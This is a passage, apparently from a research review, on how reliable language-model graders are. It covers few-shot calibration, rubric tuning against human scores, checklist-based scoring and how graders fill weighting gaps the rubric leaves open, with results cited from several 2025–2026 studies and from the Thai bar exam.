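Filtering criteria by grader agreement would skew a rubric less by importance than by subject matter. The benchmark weights each requirement, and the graders agreed on 74% of verdicts about "nice-to-have" requirements and 81% about both supporting and core ones, so a filter would remove a somewhat larger share of the minor requirements. But on reports from Gemini's research system, which both graders ranked first, kappa for the core requirements was only 0.314, compared with 0.644 on reports from the lowest-ranked system, Grok's. Filtering could therefore remove the requirements that matter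 most for telling the best reports apart. A safer use of the same estimate is to identify the disputed criteria, keep them in the rubric and have people score them.

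## Do scored examples, or tuning the rubric against human scores, help?

A grader can also learn from human scores before it starts grading. Few-shot calibration puts scored examples in the prompt, often with a short reason for each score. The model doesn't change, so every prompt has to include the examples.

Examples can show where the boundary between two verdicts lies, which definitions often leave unclear. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) labelled 49 chatbot answers for compliance with European rules on AI, data protection and security. One yes/no question is whether an answer in a sensitive context, such as health, law or finance, encourages the user to check the information or consult a professional. One answer summarises a bank's annual report without giving such advice, and the definition leaves unclear whether this context is sensitive. Dussert decided that it is not,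 because the summary informs the user without advising on a personal decision. A grader with this case in its prompt could apply the same distinction to a summary of a pension fund's accounts.

A debatable example can also teach a grader a debatable boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Another answer in the set responds to someone who wants to stop therapy after two years. It calls the frustration understandable and suggests talking to the therapist first, since progress can be hard for the patient to see. Dussert counts this as exploiting the user's vulnerability but acknowledges that experts may disagree. A grader given this example might start to treat any sympathetic advice as manipulation.

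Graders can also anchor on the examples, giving scores close to those in the prompt regardless of the new text's quality. Mostly failing examples could make a grader harsher, and the last example might influence its scores more than the first.

### Five examples per criterion

Dussert tried few-shot calibration on four small open-weight models that run on a laptop. The models graded on five criteria, which were transparency, human oversight, data privacy, non-manipulation and resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips in instructions to override the chatbot's own. Each criterion had four yes/no questions and five labelled examples in the prompt. The graders' verdicts were usable on 44 cases. The table shows the graders' agreement with Dussert's own labels, not with each other.

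| Grader | Agreement without examples (49 cases) | Change with examples (44 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | −0.2 points |

Qwen's agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection but fell by 30 points on human oversight, and these changes partly offset each other in its total. Dussert attributes the fall to anchoring. The examples may have helped on prompt injection because the graders tended to mistake an answer that describes an attack for one that obeys it, and an example can show that difference directly.

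These figures are very uncertain. With about ten cases per criterion, Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at 15 to 30 points either way. For all five criteria together, it would be roughly 7 to 14 points, about the size of the gains. The gains would also be inflated if the 25 examples came from the same 49 cases, because only 24 cases would then be new, and the prompts would have contained the correct answers to at least 20 of the 44.

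Dussert also changed the order of the four questions, without giving examples. With one new order, Phi-4-mini's agreement fell by 11.2 points, more than it had gained from the examples. A grader this sensitive to question order may well be sensitive to example order too, but the experiment did not test that.

### How many examples are enough?

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could replace one of three human annotators, in a much larger experiment with 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. It swaps one human label per item for the model's, recomputes Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats this on many random resamples. A model passes if the results show that alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

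Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 37.3% passed without examples and 35.3% with five. The effect varied by model. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate across its datasets rose from 65% to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 41% to 29%.

The pass rate also misses some large improvements, because a grader can come to agree with people much more closely and still fail. The next table covers four of the twelve text datasets, chosen to show the range. Its middle columns give alpha for panels of two people and one model, averaged over the eleven text models.

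| Dataset | Alpha, three people | With a model, no examples | With a model, five examples | Models that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 11 / 0 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 8 / 3 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 8 / 1 |
| SummEval | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 2 / 8 |

On the Loneliness dataset, examples helped all eleven models, but none passed. Human annotators agree almost perfectly with each other on that dataset, while models without examples do not agree with them. This suggests that the annotators share a convention that the instructions do not fully convey, and that five examples convey part of it. On SummEval, whose criteria are more familiar, examples did slightly more harm than good. Huynh and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, since GPT-4o improved when the examples answered the same essay question as the text to be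 graded.

Omar and colleagues also varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four pass/fail results changed beyond five. The two exceptions were EPIC, a dataset about irony, where results were more sensitive to the number of examples, and SOMOS, a set of ratings of synthetic speech, where two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen.

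The improvement on SOMOS is hard to interpret because the human raters' alpha is only 0.05. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a model that labels at random often passes the test when human agreement is that low, so they recommend using it only where the human alpha is at least 0.2.

### Rewriting the rubric against human scores

Few-shot calibration leaves the rubric as it is. Rubric tuning uses human scores to rewrite it, much as examiners mark sample scripts, discuss their differences and revise the mark scheme. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, automated this as a loop:

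1. The grader scores ten essays with the current rubric and explains each score.
2. The same model compares its scores and explanations with the human scores, then rewrites the rubric.
3. The grader scores 100 other essays, the validation set, with the new rubric.
4. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it agrees better with the human scores on those 100 essays.

After ten rounds, Harada and colleagues tested the best rubric on a third set of essays not used in the loop. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each mismatch by the square of its size.

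The third set is necessary because the loop keeps the rubric with the best validation result. If ten rewritten rubrics are equally good and their validation results differ only by independent chance errors, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 standard errors better than it really is, on average. This is a form of overfitting, in which a rubric suits the particular essays used to choose it.

Harada and colleagues tested five models on ASAP essay question 1 and on TOEFL11, a set of essays by learners of English. Four of the models improved on ASAP, by up to 0.47 in QWK, but only two improved on TOEFL11, by up to 0.19. The next table gives results for three starting points: the official rubric, a simplified version of it, and a single sentence asking for a rating based on the essay's content.

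| Starting rubric | ASAP: before | After | TOEFL11: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The loop cannot return a rubric that did worse on the validation essays than the one it started with, but on new TOEFL11 essays, the tuned versions of the official and simplified rubrics did slightly worse than the originals. Any advantage they had on the validation set did not carry over, so the final test has to use new essays. The loop also had fewer errors to learn from on TOEFL11 than on ASAP, but Harada and colleagues leave open whether that limited the gains.

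After tuning, the one-sentence rubric was the best on both datasets, so an evaluator may not need to start with a detailed rubric. The evaluator does need human scores, and this loop used 200. The tuned rubrics contain explicit rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s", which suggests that the loop uses human scores to write down the same kind of boundaries between scores that examples illustrate.

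Omar and colleagues got less encouraging results from automatic tuning. They tested GEPA, a general method for optimising prompts; Harada and colleagues' loop is a simplified version of it. Among the open-weight models they tried it on, 18.8% of pairings passed with GEPA, compared with 19.8% when the prompt just told the model to reason step by step.

### Fixing the rubric and fitting the scores

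Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, use human scores without rewriting the rubric in response to them. In their system, RULERS, a model converts the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, which the system then locks so that every text faces the same checklist. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supports its judgements with quotations, which a program checks against the text. The system adds up the marks into scores for a few qualities, such as organisation and use of evidence.

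The last step uses 200 human-scored texts to fit a regression that weights the separate scores, their squares and their products. The system then adjusts the regression's outputs so that their distribution matches that of the human scores. The held-out test sets ranged from 611 texts to 7,421 essays.

RULERS had the highest QWK in 14 of 16 combinations of four datasets and four older models, including GPT-4o. But the competing methods did not use the 200 human scores, so Hong and colleagues also applied the fitting step to those methods' final scores. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

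| Dataset | One direct score | Direct score, fitted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (essays by English learners) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG (text written from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

On the two essay sets, fitting direct scores to human scores produced about a third of the total gain. Hong and colleagues conclude that the rest depends on the locked checklist and the evidence as well as the fitting. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite equal, because the regression received only one number per text from direct scoring and several from RULERS. With several, it could learn how much each quality mattered to the human raters. Hashemi and colleagues' neural network also improved when it received nine answers instead of one.

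The results of removing parts of RULERS support this reading. QWK on ASAP 2.0 was 0.677 without the lock, 0.683 without the quotations, and 0.657 without the distribution matching but with the regression kept. All three are well above the 0.541 from a fitted direct score, so none of these parts alone accounts for most of the gain. A fairer test would be to ask the grader for several scores directly from the original rubric and fit the same regression to them.

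The fitting step also needs enough human-scored texts. With 50 instead of 200, RULERS reached only 0.281 on the summaries, below the 0.328 from an unfitted direct score. A formula with many terms can easily fit the quirks of 50 texts. On ASAP 2.0, 50 texts were nearly enough, giving a QWK of 0.693.

### When repeated tuning still falls short

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, tuned a grader for a harder task, judging whole software projects written by coding agents. Their rubric covers 11 qualities, from whether the code runs to how clearly the interface presents information, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Two people independently scored 56 projects, and a third reviewed their scores and reasons to set the reference scores. Shi and colleagues then revised the grader's instructions over several rounds, comparing its scores with the reference scores each time. The revisions specified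 what evidence to inspect and how severe a defect had to be for each score.

After all this, the grader's kappa with the reference scores was 0.173, averaged over the 11 qualities using expert-set weights. The two people averaged 0.542 against the same reference, but the third annotator had read their scores before setting it, which favours them. In a fairer, direct comparison, the two people had a kappa of 0.341 with each other, and the grader's kappa with them averaged 0.144.

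Shi and colleagues calculated these figures on the same 56 projects they used for tuning. Overfitting normally inflates such results, so agreement on new projects could be even lower.

They put more weight on a coarser result. The grader and the reference agreed on whether a score was zero or above zero 93.0% of the time, and the two people agreed 92.9% of the time. This agreement can be high simply because few projects deserve a zero. On robustness, the grader's scores were always within one point of the reference, but its kappa was exactly 0. A grader that gave every project a 1 would produce both figures.

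The grader agreed with the reference about as well as the people did on some qualities, such as architecture (a kappa of 0.387 against 0.397). It did much worse on whether the code runs (0.287 against 0.762), even though other agents ran the software and reported what they observed. Written instructions may not be enough when a grader has to work out whether a failure comes from the project or from how someone tried to run it.

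### Do graders tuned to the same people converge?

Harada, Hong, Shi and their colleagues all compare one grader at a time with people, so their results do not show whether tuning brings graders closer to each other. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, first selects rubrics by how well they explain human preferences, which raised graders' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. It reports agreement between raters before and after its second repair, which aims to make rubrics harder to exploit. That repair cut the "Verified Fool Rate", a measure of exploitability, from 46.4% to 36.0% but left agreement almost unchanged, with alpha slipping from 0.531 to 0.519.

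Tuning graders to the same human scores should make them agree with each other more often. If two graders give yes/no verdicts and match the human verdicts on shares a and b of the items, they must match each other on at least a + b − 1. Two graders that each match the human verdicts on 90% of items therefore agree with each other on at least 80%, but at 70% each, the guaranteed minimum is only 40%.

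If two graders match the human labels at rates a and b, they can agree with each other on at most 1 − |a − b| of the items. In Dussert's experiment, the examples helped Phi-4-mini more than Mistral. Adding the reported gains to their original rates gives about 80% for Phi-4-mini and 57% for Mistral. The most they could agree therefore fell from about 80% to 76%, even though both had moved closer to the human labels. The least they could agree rose from 23% to 37%. Within these limits, their actual agreement could have risen or fallen.

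For numerical scores, the correlation between two graders splits into two parts:

r₁₂ = r₁r₂ + ρ √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the graders' correlations with the human scores, and ρ is the correlation between the graders after controlling for the human scores. ρ is high when the models share tendencies that people don't, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

Tuning raises the first part, but it can lower the second. Suppose two graders each correlate with people at 0.5 and with each other at 0.8, which makes ρ about 0.73. If tuning raises both human correlations to 0.7 and leaves ρ alone, the graders' correlation with each other rises to 0.86. If tuning also removes some of their shared habits and ρ falls to 0.4, their correlation with each other falls from 0.8 to 0.69, even though each grader agrees more with people. This could realistically happen, since Rao and Callison-Burch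 found that models agreed with one another more than with people on all seven of their graded datasets.

How evaluators tune a panel also affects how well its graders agree. In Harada and colleagues' loop, each model rewrites its own rubric, so five graders end up with five sets of instructions, which may correct different mistakes and leave different ones behind. RULERS fits a separate formula for each grader, which should remove most differences in severity because every grader's scores end up with roughly the human distribution. On ASAP 2.0, its four graders' QWK with people ranged only from 0.68 to 0.72, compared with 0.20 to 0.48 for direct scores. But graders that are equally close to people can still disagree about particular essays. By the correlation formula given earlier, two graders that each correlate with people at 0.7 could in principle have no correlation with each other.

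An evaluator who wants a panel of graders to agree could give them all the same examples and choose the rubric that does best on average across the panel. To test this, the evaluator can compare the graders' agreement on the same fresh batch of texts before and after tuning.

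## What happens where the rubric does not settle the answer?

Scored examples and tuning help a grader find the verdict that people had in mind, but sometimes the rubric's author had none. Even a rubric that defines every criterion clearly can leave the verdict open, because it may have no rule for when one answer is better on some criteria and another is better on the rest.

A missing decision about how criteria combine is a different problem from vague wording. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes words with several separate meanings from words with one meaning and a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a definition can pick one of these. "Tall" has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Rewriting a criterion can help with both kinds of word, although borderline cases will remain. But an editor who improves the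 criteria one by one won't notice that the rubric doesn't say how to combine them.

### Two answers, four criteria and no winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and permits either of two weightings.

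| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Result** | | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

Nobody could dispute the passes and fails, but the winner depends entirely on how the criteria are weighted. A grader that picks A has in effect decided that information matters more than brevity. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the grader doesn't state the premise it added.

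They also give a rule for when a rubric supports a winner. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better, and 0 if they tie. For any permitted set of weights w that add up to 1, A's lead over B is

lead = Σ w_k x_k

The rubric supports A only if A's lead over B is positive under every permitted weighting, and supports B only if it is negative under every one. In the example, the lead is +0.40 under one weighting and −0.40 under the other, so the rubric supports neither answer. Equal weights, halfway between the two, would give a tie.

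Many rubrics list criteria without giving their weights. If we know only that every criterion counts for something, the rubric supports ranking one answer above another only if the first is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is Pareto dominance, the rule Huynh and colleagues used to combine essay scores.

Dominance, where one answer wins at least one criterion and loses none, becomes rarer as a rubric gets longer. With d criteria, each of which A can win, lose or tie, there are 3^d possible patterns, and 2(2^d − 1) of them have a dominant answer. That is 52% of the patterns for three criteria, 26% for five and 3% for ten. Real comparisons have a dominant answer more often than this, because an answer that is better in one respect is often better in others. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria, one side was dominant in 78% of comparisons,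 compared with 37% of the possible patterns, and the other 22% of comparisons had no dominant side.

### Do graders hold back when the instructions require it?

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether graders respect this limit. It contains pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. A program checks all of them, so the right scores are certain.

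In the main experiment, the graders saw only a list of which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to reply "underdetermined" whenever the criteria conflicted, meaning that each answer won at least one, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes. Of the 4,200 pairs, 2,566 had a dominant answer, 289 were equal on every criterion, and 1,345 were conflicts.

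Six open-weight models, all run without reasoning, handled every dominant and equal pair correctly. On the conflicts, they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. The last column shows how often a grader picked the same answer after Pan and colleagues swapped the labels A and B.

| Grader | Picked a winner in a conflict | Picked the same winner after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.9% | 0.0% |
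| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

Much of this was a preference for the label A. GLM chose A in both orders for 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, so it picked a different answer each time. But counting each grader's choices separately, 577 choices went to the same answer in both orders, and in every one the grader picked the answer that won more criteria, following the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

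A shared habit like this can make a panel look reliable. On nine pairs, the five graders that made any stable choices all picked the same winner. In each pair, one answer won four criteria and the other won one. If that one criterion had a weight of 0.6 and the other four had 0.1 each, the answer that won only one criterion would win by 0.6 to 0.4. It could be reasonable to give correctness that much weight against format, length and a required word.

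The graders picked a winner far more often under an ordinary prompt, which showed them the answers and the rubric, asked which answer was better overall and offered a choice of A, B or a tie. On 849 of the conflicts, the six graders picked a winner 97 to 100% of the time. The prompt hadn't told them to hold back, so picking a winner broke no instruction. Someone who asks which answer is better overall may even want the grader to make the trade-off. The verdict then depends on how the grader weighs the criteria as well as on the rubric, and another grader may weigh them differently.

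### What reasoning fixes

Rule violations almost disappeared when models reasoned through intermediate steps before answering. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 possible patterns of the five criteria, in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds. This produced 9,720 judgments in which the criteria conflicted. The models broke the rule by picking a winner in 2,075 of these without reasoning and in 2 with it. In one of those two, Qwen3 8B overlooked a criterion. In the other, EXAONE identified the four-to-one conflict but still chose the majority winner.

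When models did not use reasoning, the format of the scores mattered a great deal. Qwen3 8B wrongly picked a winner in 79% of conflicts when the scores were a list of verbal labels, but in only 8% when they were in a table. An evaluator who has to use a model without reasoning can avoid the problem by combining the criterion scores with a few lines of code.

GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger OpenAI model, also followed the rule when it had to read the answers and judge the criteria itself. Pan and colleagues gave it 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, and it correctly declined to pick a winner all 400 times. They then removed the rule and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict, with "underdetermined" still available. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases (44%), and how often it did so depended on how lopsided the count was.

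| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever one answer had won more criteria and GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner, it picked that answer. It never picked opposite answers in the two orders, although for 30 pairs it picked a winner in only one order. Choosing the answer that wins more criteria is a sensible way to fill a gap in the rubric, but it gives the required word the same weight as the correct result.

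In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner without stating how it had traded off the criteria. This figure probably overstates how difficult the problem is, because the prompt allowed an explanation but did not require one, and 52 of the 119 replies gave none at all. Asking the grader to state its trade-off might fix many of these cases, but Pan and colleagues didn't test that.

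GPT-6.1-sol stated its premises more often on less mechanical material. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of chatbot responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. On a sample of these pairs, GPT-6.1-sol found 37 conflicts between the criteria and picked a winner in 36. It stated a premise in 29 of the 36, left it out in six, and was ambiguous in one. When Pan and colleagues gave it the explicit rule, it did not pick a winner in any conflict it found.

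Better models can therefore fix failures to follow a stated rule, and they already have to a large extent. They can't infer how much the rubric's author values brevity if the author never decided. A more capable grader may describe its weighting more clearly or apply it more consistently, but that weighting would still come from the grader rather than the author.

A complete rule would not produce full agreement either, because graders also score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs on which all four human raters saw the same conflict. Even under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable replies, and three Qwen models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Every one of these verdicts was consistent with the grader's own criterion scores, so the graders had applied the rule correctly, but to scores that did not show the conflict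 the human raters saw.

### People fill the gap differently too

The same 23 pairs provide the most direct evidence that raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree on the winner. In seven of them, all four raters agreed about which response was better on each criterion but split over which was better overall. In four of the seven, raters on opposite sides had given identical criterion ratings, including how strong each difference was. The numbers are small, but no such split occurred in the 50 comparison pairs, where the criteria left no room for disagreement because one response was dominant or the two were equal.

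Differences in the criterion scores had a larger effect across MultiPref as a whole. Pan and colleagues took 2,707 cases in which a rater had an overall preference and applied the dominance rule to that rater's own criterion scores. The result contradicted the rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases, compared with 28.8% when they used the average scores of the other three raters instead. A similar test with the scores of just one other rater gave 29.9%, so averaging does not explain the increase.

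These figures measure how well a fixed rule predicts one person's preference, and they involve no language model. The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is. A rater who already prefers a response may score it higher on every criterion (the halo effect again), and the rule would then only recover that preference. But a difference of 28 percentage points suggests that even a rubric with a perfect rule for combining scores would leave much disagreement about the scores themselves.

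*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025, first titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*) compares two ways of asking for a verdict on a single criterion. Forced choice makes a rater pick one option, while a response set lets the rater mark every option that seems reasonable. Suppose two raters both think that a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic. Under forced choice, one may pick yes and the other no, and the data will show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

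The format also affects which grader looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as graders of toxicity. The usual method compares each grader with a single human label per item. It selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. People and models resolve open cases differently when they must pick one option, so forced choice can penalise a grader for picking an acceptable answer that differs from the human's.

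### Declaring a trade-off

A rubric's author can settle some conflicts without fixing exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, whose four criteria are task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. They required every weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40, so that no criterion could count more than twice as much as another.

This settles every conflict in which one side wins three criteria and loses one. Even if the lost criterion weighs 0.40 and the other three weigh 0.20 each, the majority side leads by 0.60 to 0.40. A conflict of two criteria against one, with a tie on the fourth, can remain unsettled, because the two may weigh 0.20 each and the one 0.40, which leaves the sides equal.

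The bounds settled 756 more comparisons, raising the share of the 30,425 comparisons with a winner from 78.0% to 80.5%. The new results contradicted the person's own overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one side was dominant. Some people evidently weigh the criteria outside those bounds, but most of the new results matched people's overall choices.

Choosing the bounds requires a value judgment. Pan and colleagues also tried a version that allowed the safety criterion a weight of up to 0.55. The weights of the other three criteria can then total as little as 0.45, so a side that wins all three but loses on safety no longer wins under every permitted weighting. Of the 756 comparisons, 238 were of this kind and became undecided again, although the models and the criterion scores had not changed.

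The published counts suggest that some people give safety extra weight. Among comparisons in which the person had a preference, that preference went against a three-to-one majority of the criteria in 14 of 225 (6.2%) when safety was the only criterion on the losing side, and in 14 of 498 (2.8%) when a different criterion was. With so few contradictions, the difference may be partly due to chance.

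Discovering a person's weights from their choices is harder. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier verdicts from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow down that rater's weights. This settled 110 more comparisons, but it contradicted the rater in 16 (15%) of the 106 where the rater had a preference. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even these few verdicts. A weighted sum may describe some people's choices poorly. Someone who rejects any answer with a factual error, however helpful the answer, is applying a veto, which a rubric would have to state separately.

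### A missing rule in the Thai bar exam

TradeoffBench uses artificial tasks in which the gap is deliberate. The dispute over a missing citation in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* arose from a gap in a real professional exam. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and a panel of 26 language models gave marks out of 10 to the same 15 essay answers, five for each of three questions on partnership and company law. All the graders had the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation.

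Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. For a correct conclusion, unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 point, some acceptable reasoning 2 to 5, acceptable reasoning 5 to 6, good reasoning 7 to 8, and very good reasoning 9 to 10.

One question was whether a company was bound by its director's acts. Three of the five candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1, the exception for people who deal with a company in good faith, which the official answer treats as decisive. The regulation doesn't specify how much to deduct for such an omission. The table shows the scores given by the examiners and three models that the study examined more closely.

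| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A treated the omission as fatal to the reasoning, while B and C gave credit for an argument that covered the substance of the exception without naming it. A was much harsher than the others mostly on these three answers, averaging 1.3, compared with 6.7 for B and 7.2 for C. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.5, B 6.3 and C 6.1.

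This one dispute accounts for almost all of the difference between how much the examiners agree with each other and how much the three models do. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha within each group.

| Answers | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| The two other questions (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The question with the disputed citation (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
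| All except the three disputed answers (12) | 0.73 | 0.79 |

On the ten answers to the other questions, the models agreed with one another as much as the examiners did. On the disputed answers, the models agreed more because none of the three adopted the strict reading. The figures for all 15 answers could therefore make the models seem much more reliable than the examiners.

The study sorted all 26 models in the panel by their average score on the three disputed answers, counting an average of 5 or more as close to B and C, and 3 or less as close to A. By this measure, 22 models were close to B and C, including large and small models from many companies. Three were in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano was close to A. Nano gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5, so even it did not apply the strict reading consistently.

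"Close to B and C" overstates the match for some of these models. On the first answer in the table, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave a compromise band that none of the examiners had used. Across the wider panel, agreement on the 12 undisputed answers also fell short of universal, which is how the study describes it. One model averaged 4.7 on those answers and another 7.4.

The usual methods of choosing a grader would favour this compromise. The examiners' average for the first answer is 5.3, so a grader that gives 5.5 is only 0.2 points off, while one that matches examiner B is 1.7 points off and one that matches examiner A is 4.3 points off. An evaluator who picks the grader closest to the average would therefore reject any grader with A's reading, and might prefer one whose score no examiner would have given.

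The sample is very small, and the "minority reading" is one person's opinion of three answers that all omit the same section. With 30 examiners, the strict reading might have been common or even the majority view. The study's interval for the difference between the two alphas runs from 0.03 to 0.76, and it treats the 15 answers as independent although three of them raise the same issue. The examiners also had not discussed their standards beforehand, so a short meeting might have settled the matter. The study shows convincingly that one missing rule can produce a large difference in alpha, but not how often exams contain such gaps or how often models all fill them the same way.

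In a further test, agreement among the three models (alpha) fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer. Both documents help graders agree where they give guidance. Some of the remaining agreement probably reflects obvious differences in quality between the essays, and some may reflect habits that the models share.

### Making the missing decision

The Bar Council could end the dispute with a one-sentence ruling that caps an answer without the decisive citation at 1 point, or at 6, or that deducts one point for the omission. Any of these would probably bring examiners' and models' grades closer together, although nobody has tested such a ruling. The best choice depends on the exam's purpose. A strict ruling suits an exam that tests whether future judges can identify the law they are applying, and a lenient one suits an exam that tests whether they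 can reason to the right result.

Clarification recovers a meaning that somebody intended, so it cannot supply the missing rule here. The examiners' labels reflect both readings, and nothing in the regulation supports one over the other. Averaging the labels or asking a language model to improve the regulation would produce a rule, but nobody would have decided that it was the right one.

People who write rules sometimes have good reasons to leave a decision open. He et al. point out that legislators who disagree can often pass a law only because its wording allows each side its own reading, and that open wording also copes better with unforeseen cases. Courts and agencies then settle the hard cases in public, and people can appeal. A committee that writes a rubric may likewise agree that answers should be both thorough and concise because it has not discussed which matters more. He et al.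 argue that language models trained or graded on written principles have no safeguards comparable to public rulings and appeals. The principles they studied require a model to be as helpful as possible and to avoid risks to humanity, but do not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

If the author can't or won't decide, the evaluator can record the comparison as undecided or send it to a person. In HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues used equal weights to pick a winner in 26,710 comparisons. The 2,222 comparisons (8.3%) that the bounded weights did not settle contained 54% of the cases in which the equal-weight winner contradicted the person's overall choice. Having people review only these comparisons could therefore catch about half of such errors.

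### When every grader fills the gap the same way

Disagreement between graders at least shows that the rubric has left a decision open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that agreement may be more worrying, because it can make one of several reasonable readings look like the only one. The paper discusses the principle about humanity's benefit, on which the five models tested by He and colleagues often disagreed. He and colleagues treated this disagreement as inconsistency to reduce. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* treats it as a sign that the principle leaves the models to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ, and they would still be making that choice if all five agreed.

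According to the paper, models have to choose a reading of the rubric to be useful, as people do all the time. The danger is that a few widely used models may repeat the same choice across an enormous number of cases, without anyone who has to justify it or hear an appeal. How serious this is depends on the rubric. A shared habit of preferring the answer that wins on more criteria does little harm when comparing travel tips, but it could matter a great deal in an exam that admits people to a profession.

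Data from He and colleagues provide some evidence that models share default readings. They told each model to read every principle narrowly and then broadly, picked out the conversations in which the two readings led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave when it wasn't told how to read the principle. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. The lean was complete for a principle about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most of the models read a principle against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

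One method already in use looks for gaps in a policy by giving a model several paraphrases of it. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who wrote the policy. This misses any gap that the model fills the same way every time. The narrow and broad instructions are a stronger test because they push the grader towards each reading. If a grader can reach opposite verdicts without contradicting the rubric, the rubric's author still has to choose between the readings, even if the whole panel agreed under the ordinary prompt.

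## When graders agree more, are they closer to human judgement?

Graders that agree more with each other are not necessarily closer to human judgement. Han and Kim's rewritten SummEval rubric brought graders closer to each other but not detectably closer to the experts. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied the question more directly in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using 42 graders, 27 of them trained or re-prompted versions of three open models. They found that graders can agree with each other as much as people agree with each other, and still agree much less with people.

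### Three correlations

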